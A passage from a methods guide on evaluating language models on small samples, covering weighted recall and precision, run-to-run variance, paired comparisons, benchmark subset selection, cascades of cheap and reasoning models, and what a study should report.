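| Keyword present | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 72 | 8 | 12 |
| Keyword absent | 9,000 | 300 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The weighted counts are 72 × 5 + 1 × 30 = 390 true positives, 100 false negatives and 120 false positives, which give a recall of 80% and a precision of 76%. Without the weights, recall would be 88% and precision 84%, because the sample contains many notes that mention falls in obvious words.

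Large weights make the estimate sensitive to single errors. One more miss among the 300 notes without a keyword would lower recall from 80% to 75%. Sampling more of that group would reduce this sensitivity but would require reading many notes that mention no fall. The researcher should also choose the groups and sample sizes before looking at the reasoning model's answers.

### More items or more runs

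A reasoning model samples its trace, so it may label the same record differently on a second run. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models 30 times on each of six tasks, and did the same with ten prompting strategies on one ordinary model. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of paired runs, so comparing single runs would fail to show its lead nearly a quarter of the time. R1's scores varied more between runs than those of any other model except one of the large Qwen3 models. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic model, found much less variation, with almost 90% of its results changing by less than one point between runs. The largest variation was on a test with only 100 questions.

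Miller's formula shows how repeats and items trade off. If the model answers each of n items K times, the variance of its average score is

( V + S/K ) / n,

where V measures how much the model's chance of success varies from item to item, and S is the average variance between runs on the same item. Repeats shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, where the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is 1/12 and S is 1/6. With 1,000 calls to spend, testing 1,000 items once gives a standard error of 1.6 points, and testing 200 items five times gives 2.4. New items are always the better buy if they cost nothing beyond the call.

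Repeating runs on the same records makes sense when labelled records have run out or are expensive. If labelling a record costs c times as much as a model call, the best number of runs per record is about √(c × S/V). In the same example, if labelling costs eight times as much as a call, the best number is about four.

S is easy to estimate from a pilot. For yes-or-no labels, it equals half the share of records on which two runs disagree. The safety classifier's repeated verdicts differed only 2.5% of the time, so its S is about 0.0125. At an accuracy of 80%, total variance is 0.16, and repeats could remove at most 8% of it. For a labelling task this stable, money is better spent on more records than on repeats.

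Repeated runs help more when two models have similar scores. Models tend to find the same items hard, so comparing them item by item, in a paired test, removes much of the variation between items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that run-to-run noise was usually most of the remaining variation. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test and by 8 points in a paired one. Pairing combined with averaging over many runs cut this to between 2 and 4 points. These results come from tests with right-or-wrong answers, many of them in mathematics and programming, where traces probably vary more than they do on a question about a fall.

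Planning a comparison means putting all of this into one formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, a study needs

n = 7.85 × ( ω² + S_A/K_A + S_B/K_B ) / δ²

items, where ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' chances of success. Miller's example, with ω² = 1/9 and no noise between runs, needs 969 items to detect a 3-point difference. (The correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes actually gives ω² = 1/12, and 727 items.) Adding the run-to-run variance of 1/6 for each model raises 969 to about 3,900.

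Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable token, may not remove the noise. In Miller's example it only moves the variance from runs to items, because a model that was right 60% of the time on an item is now always right on it, and one that was right 40% of the time is always wrong. It can also shift the average score. Potatmitis and colleagues found that scores still varied about as much at temperature zero in their tests of prompting strategies.

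Repeating an identical prompt also doesn't capture the error that comes from the prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that ordinary confidence intervals leave out the effects of prompt wording and the choice of judge model. As the number of items grows, those intervals narrow around a figure that may be wrong. Spreading a fixed number of calls across these sources of error roughly halved the error on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. If a study is limited to three runs per record, using three wordings of the question may be more informative than repeating one wording three times.

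### Choosing a better subset

Researchers have tried to find small sets of questions that can stand in for a whole benchmark. *tinyBenchmarks* did this for MMLU with item response theory, a method from educational testing that models the chance of a right answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. According to *MINCE* (2026), it grouped similar questions using the answers of about 296 earlier models, then kept 100 representative ones. Hugging Face puts the error at about 2% and the size of the original test at 14,000 questions. Flash-HELM evaluates models in stages on HELM, a large suite of tests from Stanford. It runs tests that need little compute on every model and uses the full compute only on the best. This kept nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less compute.

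Both came out of work on ordinary models, and later comparisons have been less favorable. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, examined how far apart two models must be for a small subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 items, no selection method reached that rate for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. Close comparisons often needed about 250 items, and at that size a random sample did about as well as a selected one. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) also found that choosing items by item response theory did not reliably beat random selection at any subset size.

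In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on 70 benchmarks. The table gives the average error, in points, on the 44 text benchmarks.

| Share of items kept | Random | *tinyBenchmarks* | BestRand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.37 | 7.45 | 6.27 |
| 10% | 3.17 | 3.26 | 2.67 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.45 | 0.85 |

Each method could learn from only five earlier models, which puts *tinyBenchmarks* at a disadvantage, and the methods that learn from past answers improved when they had more. A few of the random samples were much too easy or too hard for nearly every model. BestRand, the researchers' own method, reduces that risk. It runs five cheap models on a random pool four times the size of the final subset, draws 128 candidate subsets from the pool, and keeps the one on which the cheap models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. This would suit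 extraction, where cheap models can read a few thousand records at little cost. An unlucky subset does less harm to a paired comparison, since it shifts both models' scores in the same direction.

Selecting test questions based on past answers is difficult for reasoning models. When Ling and colleagues used older models to build subsets and tested them on newer ones, *tinyBenchmarks* had a larger error than random sampling, 2.27 points against 2.01. Wang adds that a small number of questions, however carefully chosen, cannot give a reliable signal when a model's answers vary a lot between runs. Savings are also smaller for agents, with Hugging Face reporting reductions of only 2 to 3.5 times.

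### Running the costly model where cheap ones disagree

Another common plan is to run two cheap models on every record and the reasoning model only where they disagree. This spends the money on records that are probably hard, but the results are easy to misread. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of two disagreeing models is right, so the cheap models' accuracies on these records must average 50%. Almost any competent third model will score higher than that.

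Suppose the cheap models disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 records and each is right on 500 of those. The reasoning model gets 700 right, a lead of 20 percentage points. The cheap models agree on the other 9,000 records and are right on 97% of them. Assuming the reasoning model would give the same answers there leaves out both its own mistakes and any shared errors it would have corrected.

The fix is to also run the reasoning model on a random sample of the agreements and weight the results. In a sample of 300, each record represents 30. If the model gets 288 right, its estimated overall accuracy is (700 + 288 × 30) / 10,000 = 93.4%. The cheap models each score (500 + 8,730) / 10,000 = 92.3%. The reasoning model's lead shrinks from 20 points to 1.1, and four more errors in the sample would erase it.

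Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 papers on more efficient evaluation in *Are We Testing Too Much?* They describe this kind of weighting as the way to estimate the score on the full test set from a selective sample. They also warn that stopping an evaluation early requires a statistical rule designed for it. When no real difference exists, a researcher who checks the p-value after every batch and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05 will find one far more than 5% of the time.

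### What to report

Readers can judge a subset result, and other researchers can repeat it, if the study reports the following:

- the exact model version, including any distillation or quantisation, and the dates of the runs
- the thinking setting or effort level, and the sampling temperature
- the token limit, how many answers it cut off or left unreadable, and how the study scored them (the tumour-coding study allowed 20 tokens and left invalid codes out of its accuracy figures, but reported their number)
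- the full prompt for each model
- the rule for choosing the subset, the number of positives and negatives for each fact, the prevalence in the full data, and whether every model saw the same items
- the number of runs, the error bars, and every comparison that the researchers tried
- the input and output tokens, and the cost in money or machine hours
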